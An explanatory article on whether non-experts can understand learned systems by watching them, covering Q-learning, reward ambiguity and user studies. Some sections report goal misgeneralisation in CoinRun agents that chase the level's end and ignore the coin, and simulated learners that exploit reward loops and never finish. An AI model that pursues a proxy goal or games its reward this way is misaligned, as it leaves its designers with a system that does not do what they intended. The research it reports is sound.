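# Whether watching learned systems act makes them interpretable to non-expert users

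## What there is to watch in a learned system, and what a viewer might learn

In artificial intelligence research, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand what a computer system does and why. Most interpretability tools are made for engineers, but people with no training in machine learning also have to deal with these systems. Efforts to help them often begin by letting them watch a system act. They might see a video of a robot performing its task, or a web page that uses colour to show what happens inside a language model as it completes a sentence. Whether watching helps them understand the system depends on what they see and what counts as understanding.

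A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. In a hand-written spam filter, one could find the line that sends messages with a certain phrase to the junk folder. A learned filter has no such line, because it uses a fixed recipe to combine the incoming message with its adjusted numbers, called parameters or weights.

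While processing a message, the program also computes numbers that researchers call activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations differ from one input to the next. The two are easy to confuse on a screen. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets newcomers look inside a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tool's display comes from activations, specifically the model's intermediate state at one layer of its processing and one position in the text. Typing another sentence therefore changes the display completely, even though the parameters stay the same.

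### A robot in a corridor

Much of the research on watching learned systems uses reinforcement learning agents, systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward over time. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, under a scheme its designers chose. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may fix a single action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. Many agents derive their policy from Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward to expect from taking an action in a given situation, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

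Imagine a robot in a corridor with an exit at the right-hand end. It can step left or right. Reaching the exit brings a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other step brings nothing. The robot's program keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each cell, all of them zero at the start, and after every step it revises one entry by a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

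Here s is the cell where the robot stood, a the step it took, r the reward it got and s′ the cell where it ended up. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value in the new cell. The discount factor γ shrinks future reward a little for each step of delay. The expression in square brackets is the error, or what the step turned out to be worth minus what the table had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the program corrects at once. In this example, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

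On its first run the robot wanders, and every entry stays at zero until it steps from the last cell into the exit. Nothing follows the exit, so the future term is zero, and the entry for "right" in the last cell becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the next run the robot at some point steps right from the cell before it into the last cell. This step still earns no reward, but the last cell now has an entry of 0.5, so the update gives 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Value spreads backwards along the corridor in this way over repeated runs. With more visits, the entry beside the exit rises through 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1, and the one before it rises towards 0.9.

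A person watching the robot sees none of these numbers. Suppose the robot takes the step with the higher Q-value, picks at random when the two are equal, and on one step in ten moves at random regardless of the Q-values, to keep exploring. In the cell before last, it goes right about half the time at first. When the entry for "right" reaches 0.225, with "left" still at zero, it goes right 95 per cent of the time (nine steps in ten because of the Q-values, plus half of the random ones). It goes right just as often when the entry reaches 0.6 or 0.9. On video, the robot moves back and forth at first, then turns towards the exit more often.

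Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, measured the same gap in a slightly larger world, an eight-by-eight grid where a simulated cleaning robot earned reward for reaching dirt patches and the exit and lost it for breaking vases. They tracked the size of the error term, averaged over five steps at a time. Large corrections came within the first 2,400 steps, before any visible rise in the rate at which the robot collected reward. That rate was level from about step 2,500, but corrections continued in slowly shrinking waves. The study had no human viewers, and a grid world is a toy, but the result shows clearly enough that the error term can change before the robot's behaviour does and keep changing after the behaviour has settled.

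A table works only when there are few situations. For larger problems, Saulières explains, a neural network replaces it, taking the situation as input and computing the Q-values or the policy. In the corridor, the Q-values are the parameters, since training adjusts them one by one, and anyone can read off that 0.5 is the value of a step towards the exit. Training a network adjusts its weights instead. Each Q-value depends on many weights and each weight affects many Q-values, so no single weight is the value of a particular step.

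### Four things to show

The simplest thing to show a person is finished behaviour, which is what the system does after training, such as a chatbot's replies or a robot's movements on film. Footage always has a scope. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern one action, one sequence of actions or the whole policy, and a film of the corridor robot starting in the middle is a sequence. It does not show what the robot would do in the cells to the left, where the policy may be poor or still at zero.

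Recordings can also show how behaviour changes during training. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) saved a simulated cleaning robot's policy every 500 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), recorded the robot acting on the saved policies, and cut the recording into early, middle and late clips. In the corridor example, similar clips would show the robot stop dithering beside the exit first, and further back later. That order reflects how the robot learns, and viewers couldn't see it by watching only the fully trained robot.

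A viewer can also be shown a system's internal numbers: the Q-table, the weights of a network, or its activations on some input. Non-experts nearly always see these numbers translated into another form. PatchLens, for example, displays a grid with a row for each token of the sentence and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the tokens closest to the model's state at that point, so the reader sees words instead of long lists of numbers. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the words indicate what information is present at a layer but do not establish that the model uses it, and that later layers may overwrite it.

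Lastly, a person can give the system their own inputs and see how it responds. Someone using the corridor robot might move the exit to the left-hand end. The table has entries for cells but none for exits, so the robot would keep heading right until enough fruitless steps had lowered the old values. Hours of ordinary footage would not show this. One tool can combine several of these methods. In PatchLens, people type their own sentences and read the resulting internal states. They can also tamper with the system by dragging a state from one sentence into another, then watch the prediction change.

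### Five things to learn

"Understanding a system" covers at least five kinds of knowledge, and researchers test them in different ways.

A viewer may learn what the system will do next. Forward simulation tests this by asking people to predict the system's action on a case they have not seen. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests extending the test to the next several actions, or asking which action the agent rates worst.

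A viewer may learn what the system is trying to achieve. For a reinforcement learning agent, this has an exact answer because the designers specified the reward. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses this in its test, in which users see a randomly chosen agent with an explanation of its decisions and say which goal it is pursuing. What an agent is trying to do over its next few actions has no such exact answer, and *Objective Metrics* identifies no objective method for determining it.

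Third, a viewer might learn where the system fails, which for many users is the most useful thing to know. A typical test shows people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and counts how often they rely on the correct ones and reject the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls this skill trust calibration, which means knowing when to trust the model and when not to.

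A viewer might also work out how the system learned. After each clip, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues asked viewers how they thought the robot learned and had them estimate, as a percentage, how far it had learned the task. The researchers could compare the percentages with the robot's actual progress. Free answers are harder to score because someone has to decide how closely a lay phrase such as "trial and error" matches an algorithm.

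And a viewer may learn what the parameters do. One can test this with questions about how the model works, or by asking what would follow from a change: if somebody overwrote the 0.225 with −1, which way would the robot usually step from that cell? (Left, since zero is higher.)

In practice, a viewer can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone who knew every parameter could in principle compute every next action, and in the corridor this would not take long, but no human viewer can do it for a network of any real size. Most people know that a chess program aims to win, but few can predict its moves. A viewer might predict the corridor robot perfectly while believing that it is drawn to the right-hand wall. Knowing the Q-learning rule isn't enough to predict which way the robot will turn, because that also requires the table. Even the full table doesn't show how the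 robot learned, since a programmer could have typed in the same numbers by hand.

Feeling that one understands a system is also different from understanding it. In the goal-identification study, users' confidence and their ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with how often they named the right goal, and the explanations led them to overestimate their ability. Studies therefore need to measure calibration, the match between how well people think they understand and how well they score, separately. *A Comprehensive Perspective* observes that studies with non-experts typically measure task performance, trust calibration or self-reported understanding and trust. It cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that results were often inconsistent across such measures and attributed this mainly to the variety of evaluation methods. Some inconsistency is to be expected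 anyway if the measures capture different kinds of knowledge.

### Who counts as a non-expert

In this section, a non-expert is a person with no training in machine learning. Researchers use the word more loosely. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate knowledge of the subject matter, data analysis and AI. A cardiologist reading the output of a diagnostic program may know a great deal about the subject matter and nothing about AI. An office worker recruited online to judge the same output may know nothing about any of the three. Researchers may call both of them non-experts.

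Expertise affects what people want to see. *A Comprehensive Perspective* describes a study of 36 participants with a tool that builds machine-learning models automatically. The machine-learning experts examined the steps of the process and their intermediate outputs, while the others prioritized a simpler stand-in model that imitated the whole process. Expertise may also affect how readily people defer to a machine. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on decisions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had professionals doing tasks like those of their own jobs. This suggests that expertise may reduce the bias, but the professionals differed from the online workers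 in motivation as well as knowledge, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Readers often cannot tell what a study's participants knew. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most of the studies they reviewed recorded only participants' own ratings of their expertise, and they recommend firmer indicators such as education, role and years of experience. In medicine, most studies do not assess participants' knowledge of machine learning at all, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025).

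The work on watching is uneven in the same way. Lincroft and colleagues tried out their ideas on thirteen philosophy graduate students. None had a background in machine-learning research, though most had just learned about the architecture of language models at a summer school. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people, five of them students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. For a larger study, they then recruited 34 people online by age, fluency in English and a good record on the recruitment site, and gave them all a lay introduction to reinforcement learning. They asked these participants whether they had children or a pet, but report no question about experience with AI.

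## What behaviour can reveal about the system that produced it

Two corridor robots can look identical on film while holding different Q-values, because how often a robot follows the higher value in a cell doesn't depend on the size of that value. One may also have learned from reward, and the other by copying recordings of the first. Neural networks can differ internally in even more ways while behaving identically. A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes one activation. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, many weights move but the outputs stay the same. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and behaviour cannot show which ordering a network has.

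Most viewers care little about the order of the units and are more likely to wonder what goal the system is pursuing. As with the order, several answers can fit the same footage.

### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Engineers mostly want it so that machines can learn tasks from human experts, but anyone trying to guess a robot's goal by watching it faces the same problem. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward over time. Roughly, a reward qualifies if the policy's action always leads somewhere at least as valuable as any other action would. Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then collects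 the same total (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

One could simply exclude the zero reward, but more sensible candidates remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, mapped out how much ambiguity different kinds of evidence leave. One source of it is a transformation called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, with zero for the end of the run, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

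R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where the run began, so the best policy stays the best. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 1 in the last cell and 0.9 in the cell before it. Stepping into the exit used to bring a reward of 1 and now brings 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Stepping right into the last cell brings 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Stepping left out of the last cell brings 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. If Φ continues this way (0.81, 0.729 and so on), the new scheme never rewards reaching the exit and penalizes every step to the left. A robot that has fully mastered either scheme heads right from every cell, so a viewer could not tell from any film of this corridor which scheme it learned from.

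Skalse and colleagues proved that behaviour leaves an agent's reward ambiguous even with infinite data, and they found recordings of optimal behaviour more ambiguous than almost every other source they compared. An optimal agent never enters some situations, and the reward there could be nearly anything. Mistakes can be more informative. If an agent errs more often when the error loses less reward, its error rates show how much better one action is than another, although rewards that differ only by potential shaping still produce the same error rates. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, while an over-optimistic one takes the risk, which shows the direction of the larger reward.

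A viewer who only wants to predict the robot in this corridor doesn't need to know which candidate reward is correct, since they all predict the same steps. The ambiguity matters when the surroundings change, because the candidates may then predict different behaviour. Footage from several environments could therefore reduce it. These theorems assume that the agent fits a known model of decision-making, such as perfect optimality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

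### Agents that may plan badly

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. It splits an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. If the planner can be anything, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The corridor robot may earn reward at the exit and plan well, or lose reward there and plan as badly as possible. It may also have no reward and a planner that always outputs "go right". Watching the robot in more corridors would not show which explanation is right, because each explanation's planner can be chosen to fit the robot's behaviour in all of them.

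When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They showed that some absurd pairs come close to the minimum, since a few instructions can build them from the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given also adds very little to the program's length. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation cannot supply.

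The paper's further claim, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, is open to challenge. It rests on the qualitative points that human biases are intricate and that nobody has yet found a simple account of them. But an intricate explanation may still be the shortest way to generate intricate behaviour. The same reasoning also seems to rule out relying on simplicity in physics, since one could "explain" the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists every event, yet physicists do not give up on simplicity for that reason. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it is about as simple as the original.

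In practice, researchers add assumptions and test how much they help. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from the behaviour of simulated agents with built-in flaws, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that they knew its reward on some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong flaw, but the errors from approximating the planner with a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning it.

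People watching a reinforcement learning agent already have some of this help, because its designers know which reward they trained it on. But in a new setting, the agent may pursue something other than that reward.

### The coin and the exit

Suppose a game character has learned either to fetch a coin or to reach an exit, and the coin always lies at the exit. A viewer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each film of the character multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by how many times more probable the film is under the first. With the coin at the exit, every film is equally probable under both explanations, so the multiplier is 1 and the viewer is still at 50 per cent after a thousand films.

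Now someone moves the coin to the other end of the level. Suppose each kind of agent goes to its own goal 95 per cent of the time and to the other object the rest of the time. If the character goes to the coin, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and one film raises the viewer's confidence that the agent is seeking the coin from 50 to 95 per cent. A second film with the same outcome raises it to 99.7 per cent.

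Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents in CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

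Moving the coin ruled out one explanation but left at least two, since the agent might have learned to move right or to seek the wall at the end of the level. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates suggested that the agent sought the wall, because they were highest at the end of the level and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so a person who had looked only at the critic's estimates would have inferred the wrong goal.

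The team ran similar tests in mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Every video of its training would have been equally consistent with "seek lines" and "seek yellow things".

In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

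Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a program that simply kept moving or jumping right. Scores of this kind are therefore weak evidence about goals. Suppose a viewer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be seeking the coin or just moving right. If a true coin-seeker succeeded 95 per cent of the time, seeing the agent collect one coin would raise the viewer's estimate that it was seeking the coin from 50 per cent to only 63 per cent, because a right-mover also collects many coins in passing. Watching the whole run is more informative. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

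The same researchers reported a remedy. Their program generated two candidate rewards and showed a person one picture for each. The person chose the right one, and after further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary, and its owners tested it on this one game.

### Building a mechanism and guessing one

*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, uses thought experiments about simple machines to examine how behaviour relates to mechanism. In one, a cart has a light sensor on each side and a motor on each rear wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If there is a lamp to the left, the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns towards the lamp, accelerating as it gets closer. An onlooker might call this aggression. Two wires between the sensors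 and motors are enough to make the cart move this way, but a camera and an elaborate lamp-chasing program could do the same, and the onlooker cannot tell which is inside.

Braitenberg called the general principle the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the notes to a computer simulation of the carts, explains that creating a structure that yields some behaviour is much easier than guessing the structure from the behaviour. Analysis is harder because it has to rule out every other mechanism that would have produced the same behaviour, while a builder needs only one that works. The carts are imaginary, but Shalizi's review of the book notes that all of them could be built and that engineers made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

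Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity (quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors*, 2015). Thought experiments cannot establish this claim, because it is about viewers.

### Choosing the tests

An analyst who can choose a machine's inputs can learn more about it than one who only watches. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), using machines with a few internal states that an experimenter can investigate only through inputs and outputs.

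Suppose a box has two buttons, four states and a lamp that is on only in state 4. Button A takes the box from state 1 or 3 to state 4, and from state 2 to state 1. Button B takes it from state 1 or 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to state 4. An observer finds the lamp off and wants to know which state the box is in, but can only watch someone else press the buttons. If that person presses A first, the observer can never tell whether the box started in state 1 or state 3, because both lead to state 4. Pressing B first would have distinguished them, because the lamp would have come on from state 3 but stayed off from state 1.

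But pressing B first erases the difference between states 1 and 2, so no sequence of presses can identify a box that starts in state 1. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states Moore's theorem that some machines have an experiment to distinguish each pair of states, but no single experiment that can determine which state the machine started in. Two copies of the box in the same state would solve the problem, since an observer could press A on one and B on the other. People with a saved copy of a learned system have this advantage, because they can restart it from the same point for every test.

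Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed how a learner can work out the entire behaviour of a machine that has a finite number of states and accepts or rejects strings of symbols. The learner may ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, and may also propose a complete description of the machine's behaviour. If the description is wrong, a teacher supplies a string on which it fails. With both kinds of question, the learner always arrives at the exact behaviour, and the number of questions stays manageable as the machines get larger.

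Neither kind of question is enough alone. Any finite list of accepted and rejected strings is consistent with infinitely many behaviours. A box with two buttons might act normally except after one particular sequence of 20 presses, and there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of that length. With proposals alone, no method can learn all such machines in a manageable time, according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*.

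Someone testing a neural network can try inputs but has no teacher who could confirm a description of everything it does. They can instead check the description against random test cases, an alternative that *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares with proposing descriptions to such a teacher. A description that passes enough of these tests is probably right about most cases of the kind sampled, though it may be wrong about rare ones. The theory also assumes a learner who chooses each question well, and only studies of people trying out systems can show how well non-experts do.

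### What behaviour can support

Of the five things a viewer might learn from a system's behaviour, the best supported is what the system will do next. A viewer can predict this without forming an opinion about its goals or parameters, as long as the new situations are similar enough to those in the footage. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent on its training levels could have predicted its route very well, but could then have been wrong as soon as the coin was in a different place.

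Footage can show that a system sometimes fails, but no amount of it can prove that the system never will. If an agent failed in 1 per cent of situations, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that 300 randomly chosen films showed no failure. Viewers also need to know what the system is supposed to do in order to recognise a failure. An agent that runs to the end of a level looks competent to anyone who doesn't know it was meant to collect the coin.

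Viewers can narrow down an agent's goal from its behaviour if they assume it plans reasonably well and see it in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Their conclusion then depends on which candidates they have considered. For example, someone would build a wall that the agent could pass through only if they had thought of "move right" as a possible goal.

A system's behaviour after training gives almost no evidence of how it learned. Recordings from training can rule out some methods. In the corridor, for example, Q-learning improves first beside the exit, whereas a robot copying recordings of complete runs would probably improve in all the cells at about the same time. But recordings cannot distinguish methods that pass through the same visible stages, or show learning that never changes the behaviour, such as the late corrections in the vase-and-dirt grid world.

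Parameters are the hardest thing to learn from behaviour. Even with perfect answers to every question, Angluin's learner recovers only a machine that acts like the hidden one, and the two may have different states and transitions. To find out what a particular weight does, someone has to look inside the system or change the weight.

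## What people infer when they watch a system learn

People readily explain movement by what the moving thing wants, even when it is a cardboard shape. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The first group, 34 women, were asked only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story.

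The researchers asked 36 more students to treat the shapes as persons and say what each was like. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half described two men fighting over a woman. Another 44 students watched the film backwards and answered some of the same questions. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, from an executioner visiting a prisoner to parents quarrelling over a child. This suggests that the 36 students agreed a good deal because of how the shapes moved, and not only because people tend to see moving shapes as human.

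Heider and Simmel did not study whether the answers were correct, and the cardboard shapes had no motives for viewers to identify. But a learned system has a training procedure, stored numbers and often a reward, so a viewer's statement about its goal or how it learns can be true or false.

### Working back from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed an account of how viewers get from movement to goal. A viewer assumes that the agent takes a fairly efficient route to whatever it wants, and asks which goal would make the observed route sensible. In symbols:

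P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal, and the second is how plausible the goal was before the agent moved. The reasoning is the same as with the coin and the exit, but here it serves as a theory of how ordinary viewers think, tested by whether it predicts their answers.

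In the study, 16 people watched short animations of a dot crossing a maze with three places marked A, B and C, and rated how likely each was to be the dot's destination. In some mazes, the shortest route to B went through a gap in a wall. When the dot went around the wall instead, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps led equally well to both.

The version of the theory that fitted best allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions correlated 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal. But a much cruder rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. A second group of 16 saw longer paths and judged what the dot had been aiming at earlier. Here the correlations were 0.95 for the theory and 0.91 for the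 crude rule. The theory and the rule make similar predictions for most paths, so the evidence that viewers consider the whole route comes mainly from cases like the gap. Baker and colleagues had also told everyone that the dots were intelligent aliens, so viewers did not have to decide whether there was a goal at all.

Someone who reasons in this way about a learning robot may misinterpret what it does. The versions in the study explain a detour as erratic movement, a change of goal or an errand on the way, and all of them assume that the agent already knows its surroundings. When the corridor robot first steps back and forth, nothing in its table favours the exit yet, so these steps are not a change of goal. To understand them, a viewer needs to recognise that the robot still has something to find out.

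### Watching two robots learn

Hilpert and colleagues, who made the clips of a cleaning robot at three stages of training, also asked viewers what they inferred about learning. They began with nine interviews of about 45 minutes each. The interviewees thought aloud while watching a Q-learning agent, shown as an elf, learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Some watched two long videos and others watched six clips. Those who watched the clips made about three times as many statements.

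The researchers sorted the statements into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decision making and its learning mechanisms. Decision making had the most mentions (50) and learning mechanisms the fewest (18), even though participants had been told to talk about learning rather than behaviour.

The second study used 34 online participants and two robots. The cleaning robot had a Q-table. The other robot was an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. It learned with neural networks, and earned reward for bringing the box closer and a large bonus for delivering it. After each of six clips, viewers estimated how far the robot had learned its task and answered an open question on each theme. That gave 816 answers (34 people, six clips, four themes), in which the researchers counted 1,105 separate inferences. Within each theme they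 found three kinds of attribution and one kind of denial:

| Theme | What viewers attributed to the robot | What some denied |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; doing it quickly, accurately or safely; finding out about its surroundings | That it had a goal |
| Knowledge | What the task is; how to carry it out; where things are | That it knew enough |
| Decision making | Random or trial-and-error moves; relying on past experience; aiming at an expected result | That it made decisions |
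| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback and practice; reasoning and memory | That it was learning |

Statements that the robot lacked knowledge, or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings, became rarer as training went on and had almost disappeared by the last clips. Viewers who know they are watching a learner evidently think it has something to find out, but they drop this idea once its behaviour settles, even though it may still be learning.

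As a group, the viewers judged the robots' progress well. Their estimates rose steadily for both robots. They rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as learning faster later, and the robots' actual rewards showed the same reversal. Viewers would not have produced this reversal just by expecting robots in training to improve. Individual viewers may still have been very inaccurate, since the comparison is between curves for the whole group.

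Nobody scored the viewers' accounts of how the robots learned. Each person answered the question about learning six times, giving 204 answers in total, and viewers explicitly named a mechanism from machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight of them. The other answers were not necessarily wrong, since "trial and error" and repeating moves that worked are both fair lay descriptions of Q-learning.

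Other answers described processes the robot did not have. One viewer thought the cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and worked through them, and another thought it was calculating the right path to the dirt. A robot with a Q-table does neither, since it only looks up the values for its current situation. Such answers fit Braitenberg's suspicion that people overestimate the complexity of a mechanism, but the study did not score the answers, so it cannot show how common these were.

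The viewers may also have picked up some of their vocabulary from the researchers. Besides the lay introduction to reinforcement learning, all 34 received a briefing before each task that explained the robot's objectives and rewards. Someone who said the robot learned from positive and negative feedback may have been repeating the introduction. People also named the robot's goals, but the briefings had already explained these, so their answers are poor evidence that they could have worked out the goals from the videos.

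The wording of the questions also matters. One interview question was about what was going on in the agent's "brain". The second study dropped that word and replaced the elf with a robot icon, but it still asked what goals and knowledge the robot had and how it made decisions. Some viewers resisted, answering that it had no goals, had no knowledge or made no decisions. Still, the second study was almost certain to find the four themes because it asked about each one. One researcher did the primary coding and colleagues reviewed the themes, but the paper gives no measure of agreement between independent coders.

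### Rewards meant as messages

People's assumptions about a learner also show in how they teach it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people give rewards as incentives for the learner to maximize or as messages about what the teacher wants.

The difference matters because a robot that maximises reward can get stuck in a loop. Suppose someone teaches the corridor robot by giving it 0.5 for each step right, 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for a step left. As a message, this clearly means "go right". But suppose the robot maximises reward, with γ = 0.9, and has reached the last cell. Leaving is worth 1. Stepping left and then right again earns 0.5 after one step of delay, which is worth 0.45. Each further round is worth 0.81 times the one before, so going back and forth for ever is worth 0.45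 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. That is more than the 1 for leaving, so the robot would never leave. The teacher could remove the loop by taking away 0.5 for each step left.

Ho and colleagues recruited online workers to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Feedback ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback containing a loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit. If a loop mixed reward and punishment, the researchers counted it as exploitable when the person training the dog thought a dog would prefer the mixture to nothing at all.

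People did not correct the problem when they saw its results. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one dog for ten simulated days. One of six learning programs controlled each dog. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a clue to the behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted feedback learned to complete the task consistently. The others tended to collect rewards along the path without entering the house, and their teachers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. A simulated teacher, however, succeeded with all six programs by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The difference between the two kinds of program appeared again when another 180 people trained dogs that made no random moves.

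The learners in these experiments were shown as dogs, and a real dog may well take praise as a message. Treating feedback as a message also makes sense among people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. The dog experiments therefore show what people assume when nobody has told them how the learner works. They don't test whether people would teach a robot the same way after an introduction to reinforcement learning.

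### When human terms help and when they mislead

Hilpert and colleagues warn that viewers who describe a robot in human terms may form false expectations and teach it badly. But there is a reasonable case for using human terms, partly because they are short. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles in their film "fight" because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Some of these terms also have rough counterparts in a Q-learning robot, whose reward resembles a goal and whose Q-values resemble expectations.

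People who think in these terms can also judge performance accurately. In another of the dog experiments, 37 people trained a dog that improved according to a fixed script, regardless of their feedback. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated 0.95 on average with its true ability. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before correlated less well, at 0.44. But none of the 37 said that the dog was entirely unresponsive to their feedback, although it was.

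On this evidence, thinking about a system in human terms does little harm when someone only needs to judge how well it does a familiar task, but it can cause problems when they have to teach it, as it did with the looping dogs.

Whether such a term is accurate depends on what else it leads a viewer to expect. The cleaning robot knows where the vases are in the sense that it will avoid those cells, but it probably wouldn't avoid a vase that somebody had just moved, because a table learned with the vases in fixed places has no entries for vases. Similarly, one inference in the interviews was that the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. This inference is fairly reliable for predicting that the agent will stay out of the holes, since falling in ends the run without a reward. But if the ice isn't slippery, the reward doesn't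 discourage the agent from walking right along the edge of a hole, where a cautious person would keep a distance.

Researchers could also use predictions like these to score what viewers say about learning. If the exit moved, a viewer who believes the corridor robot plans its route should expect it to turn round as soon as it learns of the change. A viewer who believes it repeats what has worked should correctly expect it to keep going the old way for a while. The clips in Hilpert and colleagues' study showed each robot only at the task it was training on, where viewers with either belief could have predicted the same moves.

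## Choosing which moments of behaviour to show

Hilpert and colleagues chose their clips by stage of training. Someone who wants to know how a finished system generally behaves has a different problem, because the record of its behaviour may be far too long to watch and much of it looks the same. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, gave the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. They added that people watching a long recording may give up or stop paying attention and miss the parts that matter.

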